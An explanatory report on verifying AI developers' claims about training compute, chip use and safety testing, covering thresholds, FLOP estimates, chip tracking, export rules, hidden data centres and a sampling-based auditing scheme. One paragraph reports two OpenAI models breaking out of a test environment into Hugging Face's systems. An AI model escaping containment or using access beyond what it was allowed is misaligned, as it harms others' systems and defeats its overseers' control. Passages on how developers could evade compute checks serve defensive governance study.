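# Verifying AI Developers' Compute and Safety Claims, and the Effects on Competitors

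## What is verified, who verifies it, and why rivals matter

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models make claims about how much computing power they used to train a new model, what their data centres are running, and which dangerous abilities they tested for before release. Verification means checking these claims from outside. The party being checked, usually the developer or the operator of a data centre, is the prover, and the party checking it is the verifier. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues use these terms for states that check one another's compliance with a treaty, but the terms fit a company and its regulator just as well.

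AI developers compete hard, and one that hears that a competitor has been inspected may learn something from the inspection and change its own plans. It is therefore hard to separate the question of how to check a developer's claims from the question of how the checking affects its competitors.

### Compute and thresholds

Compute means both the computing power used to train or run AI models and the chips that supply it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, written as a power of ten because the number is so large. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is measured separately, in FLOP per second.

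During training, a developer feeds a model large amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Inference is running the trained model, for instance to answer a user's question. One answer uses very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular model gives so many answers that inference can use several orders of magnitude more compute in total than training. Heavy chip use in a data center therefore doesn't prove that a developer is training a model there.

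Verifiers are drawn to compute because it is physical. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) points out that a chip performs a finite, known number of operations per second and that inspectors can count and track chips, whereas anyone can copy data, code and finished models at almost no cost. Production is also concentrated. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI*. The brief gives the views of the Board's independent scientists, not those of the United Nations.

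A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule or reporting duty applies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first, but President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also includes one. *Role of Compute Thresholds* defends thresholds only as a way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, because training compute is loosely related to a model's abilities and even more loosely to its dangers.

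Even the amount of compute used to train a model is open to argument, because there are different ways to count it. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage on broad data, while the EU's rule also counts later stages such as fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer spends 9 × 10²⁵ on pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ on the rest. The model is below the threshold if only pre-training counts, but above it under the EU's rule, which gives a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. The article cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that pace held, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in three years, and a fixed threshold would miss it.

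### Three kinds of claim, and two ways to fail

Brundage and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely. Many promises developers make, such as acting in society's interests, are too vague to verify. The verifiable claims that matter here concern how much compute a developer used, what it used the compute for, and which safety practices it followed. For each, a verifier has to determine whether the developer's declaration is both correct and complete.

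| Claim | Example | Incorrect if | Incomplete if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of compute | "The training run took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP" | The run took more | Part of the training happened at a site missing from the declaration |
| Use of compute | "Our chips only served customers in March" | Some of the listed chips trained a model in March | The developer also rents chips that it did not list |
| Safety practice | "We tested our models for help with biological weapons" | The tests never took place, or came out differently | The developer left out a bad result, or a model that only its staff use |

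Checking that a developer's declaration is correct is easier than checking that it is complete, because the verifier can examine what was declared. Completeness means that nothing was left out, and even a careful inspection of a declared site will not reveal an undeclared one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers can get around some hardware checks by renting data centre capacity in another jurisdiction. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, small sites matter as well as large ones.

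An incident in July 2026 shows the same gap in safety claims. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. One was a newly released model. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the other, more capable model was, by OpenAI's account, an internal research prototype that it never meant to release. A safety declaration covering only released products could have been entirely accurate and still have omitted that prototype.

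A verifier may be able to confirm that a developer ran a given safety test. Proving that the model is safe is harder because, in the Board's judgement, the techniques for reading a model's inner workings are still inadequate for proving much about them to an outsider. The things the Board thinks outsiders can verify now or in the near future include the amount of compute, its division between training and inference, the location of chips, the origin of training data and compliance with testing protocols.

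### Who checks, and what they can see

A regulator can see what the law entitles it to demand, but in practice much of that is self-reporting, which the Board regards as no substitute for outside checks. A hired auditor's access depends on its contract and can go deeper. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors privileged and secured access to commercial secrets that no developer would publish. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access inside the company, takes the idea further. But an auditor has no right to look for a data centre that its contract leaves out, and if the developer pays the bill, the auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Brundage and colleagues hope that concern for their reputation will keep auditors honest, as they think it helps to do in financial accounting, and they leave open who should pay.

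An international body has only the access its member states grant. In one design the Board describes, a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the firm that rents out the chips confirms the notification before letting the run begin. The body would learn who is training the model and where, without seeing the model itself.

Rival states can do some checking without anyone's permission. Through satellite images and intelligence work, they can learn roughly what chip and power infrastructure another country has, and may find a site it failed to declare. Harack and colleagues doubt that spying can supply steady, detailed knowledge of what the chips are computing. For that the states would have to cooperate, for example through a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard, where checks run on secret data and only the agreed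 result comes out. Harack and colleagues think rules about data centre computations can't be verified today, but could be after perhaps five years of serious effort. Their estimate is fairly hopeful compared with the range of expert views the Board reports, which runs from two years and tens of millions of dollars, for checks built into hardware, to impossible.

A competing company is in the weakest position to verify a developer's claims. It has no right to inspect the developer and cannot safely agree to exchange secrets with it. Brundage and colleagues warn that competitors who share research plans may violate antitrust law, and that American courts have consistently refused to accept safety as a justification for restraining competition. In the leading case, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that price competition was dangerous. Some cooperation between rivals is lawful with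 the right procedures, but a developer that wants to know how its competitors behave will mostly have to rely on a third party to find out.

### What rivals want to know, and what they may find out

Developers wanted to be able to check on their competitors well before the present alarm. The 2020 report grew out of a workshop in April 2019 and recommended ten mechanisms, including outside audits and a detailed measurement of the compute used in a single project. One of the questions behind it was whether a developer could verify that its competitors would "follow best practices rather than cut corners to gain an advantage". A developer that cannot tell what its rivals are doing may assume the worst and skimp on its own testing to keep up, and its rivals may do the same for the same reason. Brundage and colleagues presented this "race to the bottom" as a risk and did not claim to have measured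 it. OpenAI, where several of the lead authors worked, said it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms.

Harack and colleagues compare the same situation between states to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking a bargain whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both kept it. Verification helps because it lets each side hold back only if the other does.

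On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies appealed to the American government in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means holding the development of new capabilities to a speed that safety work can match. The letter came a week after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, which had shaken the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he said afterwards that the industry might have to pace itself to give society time to strengthen its defences. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the full text of the letter. The signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.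 They ask the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows that the letter's signatories are asking for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause, and that they disagree about much else. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival requires a coordinated slowdown, while his colleague Dean Ball said he did not know whether one would ever be necessary. The letter does not use the word "verify". Some signatories linked it to verification in their own comments, as did people around the letter, such as the experts who told Nolan that companies want a neutral party to confirm that a slowdown is really happening.

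The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy of the list saved that evening by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 867 people gave their names and 267 did not, and that the largest groups worked at Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62). The total was 1,224 a day later and, according to Willison (2026), 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories are individuals and make up a small share of the workforce: about 10% of Anthropic, 3% of OpenAI and 2% of Google DeepMind, according to a tally quoted by thezvi that uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. In September, the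 lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies themselves to work together on pacing, in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026).

Verification can reassure rivals only if they learn some of what the verifier finds, but they may learn more than whether a competitor kept its word. If they find out that a check took place, what it covered, or what it found, they can try to infer how advanced the developer is, how careful it is, and how strict the regulator is. For example, if a regulator reviews every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and no others, anyone who hears of a review can infer that the developer has passed 10²⁶ FLOP, even before the review has a result. If the regulator acts only on complaints, the same news suggests carelessness. Rivals often will not know which rule the regulator followed. This matters because a rival that thinks it has fallen behind has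 a reason to hurry, while one that sees a strict regulator has a reason to improve its own testing.

Something similar happened publicly in 2026. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with U.S. export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials had found capabilities in it similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models. Any competitor that read Nolan's account could infer that OpenAI had roughly matched Anthropic in the capabilities that worried U.S. officials, and that those officials would hold back a model that had them. Competitors could learn much less about how carefully either company had tested its models.

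## Checking how much compute a developer has and uses

A verifier can estimate the size of a training run from the model or from the chips that trained it. The two estimates use different records, so a developer that understated its compute would have to make both sets of figures agree.

### Two estimates of one training run

The estimate from the model starts with its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and its training tokens, the fragments of words that make up the data. For each token, the chips do roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, which comes to 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more. That gives the usual rule of thumb:

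training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. All figures in this example are hypothetical. For models that use only part of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

The estimate from the hardware needs the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they actually reached (the utilisation) and the length of the run:

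training compute ≈ chips × FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Suppose 16,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, ran at 40% utilisation for 65 days, or about 5.6 million seconds. They would have done 16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.6 × 10⁶ FLOP, which is again about 3.6 × 10²⁵.

Utilisation is the figure an outsider is least likely to know. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and a run stops when equipment fails. At 30% utilisation the same chips would have done about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 50% about 4.5 × 10²⁵. If a rule applied to runs above 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a verifier who knew only the chips and the dates could not tell whether it covered this run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not yet had formal peer review, lists estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given job as an open research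 problem.

The comparison is still useful for catching large discrepancies, though a verifier could learn almost nothing from one of a few per cent. If the developer claimed only 7.5 trillion tokens, the estimate from the model would fall to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the chips would have had to run at 20% utilisation for the two figures to match. A badly run project could have utilisation that low, but the verifier would have good reason to ask what else the chips were used for.

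### What counts as training

Both formulas cover a single run, but a finished model usually takes more than one. Suppose the developer in the example had also abandoned two earlier attempts that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, and had used 0.4 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic data and 0.8 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. It could truthfully declare either 3.6 × 10²⁵ or 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on whether the accounting rule includes this additional compute.

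*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for counting all the computation a developer uses to make a model, including failed runs and versions it trained and then discarded. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches. The paper objects that developers could then move much of a project into the exempt categories.

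Casper and colleagues' main example is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for DeepSeek-V3. According to Casper and colleagues, V3 relied heavily on distillation from another DeepSeek model, R1, whose cost the figure left out. The figure was correct for the direct costs it covered, but a compute threshold with equally narrow rules would let developers leave out the compute used to build a teacher model.

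A formula that counts only the tokens used for training will miss much of the compute used in reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring system grades them, and training then favours the better ones. Producing an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, even if the developer discards it. The EU's wording, which covers activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, seems to include this compute.

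California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used the amount of compute spent on fine-tuning to decide whether a modified model counted as a new one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that if a developer fine-tuned a model already covered by the bill using more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the result would have counted as a separate covered model. Otherwise, it would have counted as a derivative of the original.

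Casper and colleagues allow two exemptions from a developer's compute count. The first would cover the compute behind openly released models and data, which would often be impossible to trace. Regulators might withhold this exemption if the developer itself released the material shortly before, say within six months, because it could otherwise publish a half-finished model and restart its count from zero. The second would cover work done only to reduce risks to society, so that a developer does not skip a safety test to stay below a threshold. The developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that auditors can check. It could use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, for instance when it has paid for answers from another company's model.

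A broad count is easier to verify, though Casper and colleagues do not stress this advantage. A verifier measuring a data centre sees the total work done and can compare it with a declaration that covers everything. If only the final run counts, the verifier has to trust the developer's labels for all the other jobs. The safety exemption also requires some trust in those labels, and a developer could exploit it by describing ordinary improvements as safety work. Casper and colleagues concede that research benefiting several models at once will be hard to assign under any rule.

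### Where the figures come from

Only the developer has all the numbers for both estimates, so verification normally begins with its own report. Baker and colleagues propose that companies confidentially declare which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they use them for. They consider the list of clusters much less sensitive than the record of use, which would include the model itself and its training data. A signed report puts the developer's figures on record, so a regulator can later punish the developer if they are false. But the report alone can't show whether the developer left anything out, and Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* that developers have growing incentives to obscure their results.

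Cloud providers, which rent out chips in their data centres, can supply a second record. Heim and colleagues compare them to banks, which must identify their customers and keep records to prevent money laundering. A provider already has billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to work out how much compute a job used, without looking at the customer's code or data. But they say that making the classification hold up against customers who try to evade it is still an unsolved problem. The provider's information also isn't enough to show what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

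This record may not be independent for the developers that matter most. Google and Meta run their own data centres, and others have close partnerships with a provider. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when a company supplies compute to itself, which would close a legal loophole. But the company would still be reporting on itself, so an auditor would have to check the record.

Chip sales can be used to estimate a developer's compute without relying on the developer's own account. Only a few companies supply the essential equipment and parts. ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Another 1.12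 million were in China, and about 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Sales records can therefore give a rough upper limit on how many chips a developer could own, but they don't cover later transfers or rented capacity.

Location checks are meant to track chips after they are sold. In one method, a server sends a chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. A security module inside the chip signs the reply, so that another device can't easily answer in its place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent must have come from within 1,500 kilometres. Signals travel more slowly than that in practice, so the chip is closer than this limit. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that the method protects customers' privacy, because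 it needs no data beyond the exchange itself. For the same reason, it can't show whether a chip is training a model, or even whether it is in use.

Inspectors can visit a site, count the chips and compare the count with a register. This won't directly reveal an undeclared site, but chips missing from a declared site would strongly suggest that one exists. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-lawyer, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, and argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice. The objection is sound, because advance warning weakens any physical count.

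Satellite images can help find undeclared data centres, mainly by showing their cooling equipment. A data centre with computing power equivalent to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. They acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this single open analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better. The 16,000 chips in the example would draw roughly 16 MW, so satellites could probably find them if they were all in one place, but the images wouldn't show what the chips were computing.

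Electricity records can confirm a suspicion that a site is a data centre. Data centres use a lot of power steadily, day and night, whereas demand in most commercial buildings rises and falls. But cryptocurrency mines have the same steady demand, and the U.S. Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them in the United States. The search also quickly gets harder as sites get smaller, because there are many more small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A verifier also needs the utilities' cooperation, which a government that wants to protect a site could refuse.

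Whistleblowers can reveal a hidden site, a false report or a mislabelled job even when the verifier doesn't know where to look. In May 2026 the U.S. Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which, according to Senator Warner's office (2026), would reward people who report export control violations. The bill still needed House approval. Verifiers cannot count on a whistleblower coming forward, especially from a small site, where fewer people work.

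### Baker and colleagues' six layers

These sources of evidence are more useful together. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four parts: confirming that declared work took place as described, that it complied with the rules, that declared chips did no undeclared work, and that no undeclared clusters exist. They call a set of related methods that covers all four parts a "layer".

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
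|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Early versions exist, but serious security problems remain and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices outside the chips intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared use | Could work with existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around them |
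| Analog sensors | Sensors measure power use, for example, and secure computers check whether the declared work accounts for it | Could work with existing chips, but technical problems remain and the analysis probably needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Ready to introduce; success depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are |
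| Interviews of personnel | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and has precedents; success depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather information from people, networks and signals | Has precedents and may need no cooperation, but third parties can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues use satellite images and public records to supplement the scheme, not as a separate layer, because they consider this evidence less robust. The methods that rely on chips and monitoring devices mainly help check what the chips were used for.

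Baker and colleagues conclude that each of the six layers, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that states could combine them so that one makes up for the failure of another. They base this on the literature, 18 expert interviews and their own attempts to find weaknesses, but they did not test the complete system. They expect that a determined state could get around the three hardware layers until research has advanced considerably. The three layers that depend on people could start much sooner, but they are not fully independent of one another, because a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

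The scheme is also deliberately limited to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, because checks on smaller work would intrude on many more people and require more precise measurements. The training run in the example is large enough to be covered, but a later, more efficient run might not be.

### Reporting duties and chip rules in late 2026

The United States came close to collecting regular reports on compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to inform the government of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and owners of very large clusters to report their location and capacity. Cloud providers were also to identify their foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to domestic customers at the same scale.

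In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required developers and cluster owners to report quarterly. The threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is the top speed of about 100,000 of the chips in the example. The rule had not been finalized when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025.

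No general federal duty to report training compute has replaced it. In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to determine which developers it covers, but doesn't require them to report their compute regularly.

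American policy has instead concentrated on chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November, deals with companies from China and other countries under U.S. arms embargoes when they rent American chips in third countries instead of buying them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre giving such a company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of speed that accounts for the precision of the calculations. Data centres that share computing work count as one. The licence requirement can also arise after delivery, if an operator starts renting its existing chips to a restricted customer.

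Twelve million units correspond to about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilisation, 750 chips would take almost four years to complete the training run in the example. The rule therefore covers amounts of compute well below the frontier, and a restricted company could not easily avoid it by renting slightly less.

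The rule produces some of the records that Heim and colleagues asked for. Chip suppliers are expected to obtain records of a data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers, and must treat a refusal as a warning sign. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with an American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it shipped, how much and to whom. According to National Law Review, data centres already serving restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence, until mid-February 2027. The government will learn a good deal about who has access to chips in these places, but the rule doesn't require anyone to report how much compute was used to train a model.

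Its legal basis may not be secure. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had also supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it assumed it needed one. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) reports that the House has passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act.

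Rules on chip location are still pending. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check whether exported advanced chips have been diverted to countries such as China. A House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The bill would accept inspections, company statements or signals from the chip, so its strictness depends heavily on which the department chooses. The March text gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

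The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's conduct since then supports Foster's account. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that Nvidia would require foreign customers that specialise in renting out AI chips to install software that can track the chips' location for government audits. This shows that some form of tracking is practical, though not that the software would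 withstand a customer who wanted to defeat it.

By then congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China and remote access by Chinese firms. Both measures are likely to become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but Eastland described them as still awaiting the final votes. Malaysia also plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A regulator would not learn from any of these measures how much compute an American developer uses in an American data centre.

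### Hidden and scattered compute

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory sort the methods for enforcing an international agreement by the problem they solve. Some prevent people from using monitored chips to break the rules, others ensure that new chips are monitored, and the rest look for existing unmonitored chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight published proposals and found that they focused mostly on chips that were already monitored.

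Koopmanschap and Barten consider the search for hidden chips the most likely to fail. If inspectors can't work out what a monitored data centre is doing, they can have it switched off as a last resort, and governments can halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips. There is no such fallback for a site that nobody suspects exists. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if the owner doesn't try to hide them. If the owner does try, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Roughly a million chips may remain unaccounted for after further tracing, which sets a loose upper limit on how many could be hidden. Many of the unaccounted-for chips probably belong to ordinary companies that Epoch AI has not identified.

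How much this matters depends on the size of the training run the verifier wants to detect. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach four thresholds, assuming 10¹⁵ FLOP a second per chip and 40% utilisation as before.

| Threshold (FLOP) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
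| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

Four of the eight proposals would forbid training above a compute threshold, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A ban at 10²⁷ would be fairly robust against hidden sites too small for satellites to recognise, because such a site would need decades to exceed the threshold, but it could exceed 10²⁴ in a month. The strictest proposals are therefore the hardest to verify, and better algorithms will make verification harder still because regulators will have to lower the threshold.

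Checking compute is harder if a developer can spread one training run over many sites, because the verifier has to add up the compute at sites that look harmless individually. The American rule on remote access addresses this by counting linked data centres together, but that only works for data centres the government knows about.

Thorough checks on declared sites can't make up for weak detection of hidden ones. As Baker and colleagues point out, a developer that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be caught. If inspectors would detect a violation at a declared site nine times out of ten but a hidden site only three times out of ten, the system will catch a careful cheat about three times out of ten, no matter how many more inspections of declared sites it adds.

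Tracking chips from the factory would help, though slowly. If every new chip went into a monitored data centre, the verifier would have to search only for chips sold before tracking began, and those chips would gradually age and become outdated. Each year without tracking adds more chips that the verifier would later have to find.

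## Checking what the chips were used for without seeing the model

A verifier can know how many chips a developer has without knowing what the chips were used for. The developer can declare its workloads, for instance that in March it used a cluster only to answer customers' questions. But the records that would prove this contain the model, its training data and the customers' messages. The developer has good reason not to show these to a regulator that might leak them, let alone to a rival state.

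One solution is to let computers examine the records and let people see only the verdict. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes such a scheme. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published partly so that experts would point out its mistakes. The scheme is meant for an agreement between rival states, so Cankaya assumes that both sides have first-rate hackers and that a government may be cheating together with its companies. A regulator checking a company in its own country could probably drop some of the precautions.

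### One scheme from start to finish

When a customer sends a question to a chatbot, the question enters the data centre through an optical fibre, and the model's answer leaves the same way. A network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, divides the stream into groups of packets and computes a hash of each group. A hash is a short code calculated from the data. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly work out the data from the code. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. They serve as cryptographic commitments, because the verifier can detect any later change to the prover's records. The prover keeps the data and a list of which traffic belongs to which job.

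At this step the verifier has to trust that the tap works and that no traffic bypasses it. The prover worries that the tap might send out more than hashes. A splitter in the outgoing fibre gives the prover an exact copy of the signal, which it can compare with hashes it has computed itself. The prover's own equipment then receives the signal and retransmits it, so that no information can be hidden in its timing. Another splitter lets the verifier's device confirm that the hashes are unchanged. Both sides have to trust the splitters, but the simplest kind is made of fused glass, which either side can examine under a microscope.

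Perhaps months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The prover fails the check if it can't produce the data or if the data doesn't match the hash. It committed to its records before it knew which ones the verifier would pick, so it can't correct only those. The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover's list of jobs, because the next step tests it.

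The selected data goes into an auditing environment, a small set of computers inside the prover's site with no connection to any other network. Cankaya wants at least three separate systems there, built from different supply chains, with one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each system reassembles the customer's question and the model's answer from the raw traffic and runs the model again to see whether it gives the recorded result. It then screens the job against the agreed rules, checking, for example, whether it was training or inference and whether the model was on an approved list.

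Here, neither side has to trust the other's system, but each needs some trusted hardware of its own, which can be very simple. A small computer passes the inputs to a powerful AI chip, waits for the output and compares it with the result the prover claimed. The AI chip never receives the claimed result, so a rigged chip couldn't copy it to fake a match.

Finally, the systems compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short message leaves the room and goes to both sides. By default it contains little more than a pass or fail for the selected hashes. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins. The verifier can learn something even from a breakdown, and a dishonest verifier could cause one on purpose, so the parties have to agree beforehand how many faults they will tolerate.

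Some recomputations will fail to match even though the prover didn't lie, because someone recorded a setting wrongly or a chip malfunctioned. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but the checks won't deter anyone if the prover can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction. Cankaya proposes testing the system to learn its typical faults, and agreeing in advance on a procedure that reveals more and more data until the cause is clear. The draft leaves the details of that procedure open.

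The system also depends on physical security. Guards, cameras and inspections have to ensure that the equipment was installed correctly and that the chips have no other way to communicate. Cankaya doesn't specify how to set the system up securely.

The checks could also run in the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues describe. One shared centre is easier to guard than an auditing room at every site, but the prover has to send its secrets there. Cankaya leans towards rooms on the prover's premises, so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form.

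Cankaya also advises giving low priority to designing a processor that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that are almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades on mutually trusted electronics and, in Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. They had more success with systems that reveal only a narrow answer, such as CIVET, which analyses radiation measurements from a warhead and gives inspectors only a "go" or "no-go".

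The auditing computers can most easily return a pass or fail when the rule is precise. They can check mechanically whether a model is on a list, but deciding whether someone used it for fraud or covert propaganda requires judgement. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could make such judgements, though it isn't yet clear how well they would resist attempts to mislead them.

### What a random sample can prove

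Re-running everything would roughly double the developer's computing costs, so the verifier relies on a sample. Suppose a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a true record, and all k checks do so with a probability of (1 − f)^k. Therefore:

chance of catching at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 300, the chance that at least one of those checked is false is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The table gives the chance for other sample sizes and for rarer violations.

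| Records checked | 1% false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | over 99.99% | 63% |

The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Three hundred checks are as informative about a billion records as about a million, so sampling stays practical in a huge data centre. But catching a violation that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many checks.

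Sampling works well against a prover that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it, which cryptographers call a covert adversary. Such a prover is deterred if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds what it hopes to gain. It also has to escape detection in every audit. If 0.1% of the records are false, a single audit of 300 records will probably miss them, but ten such audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

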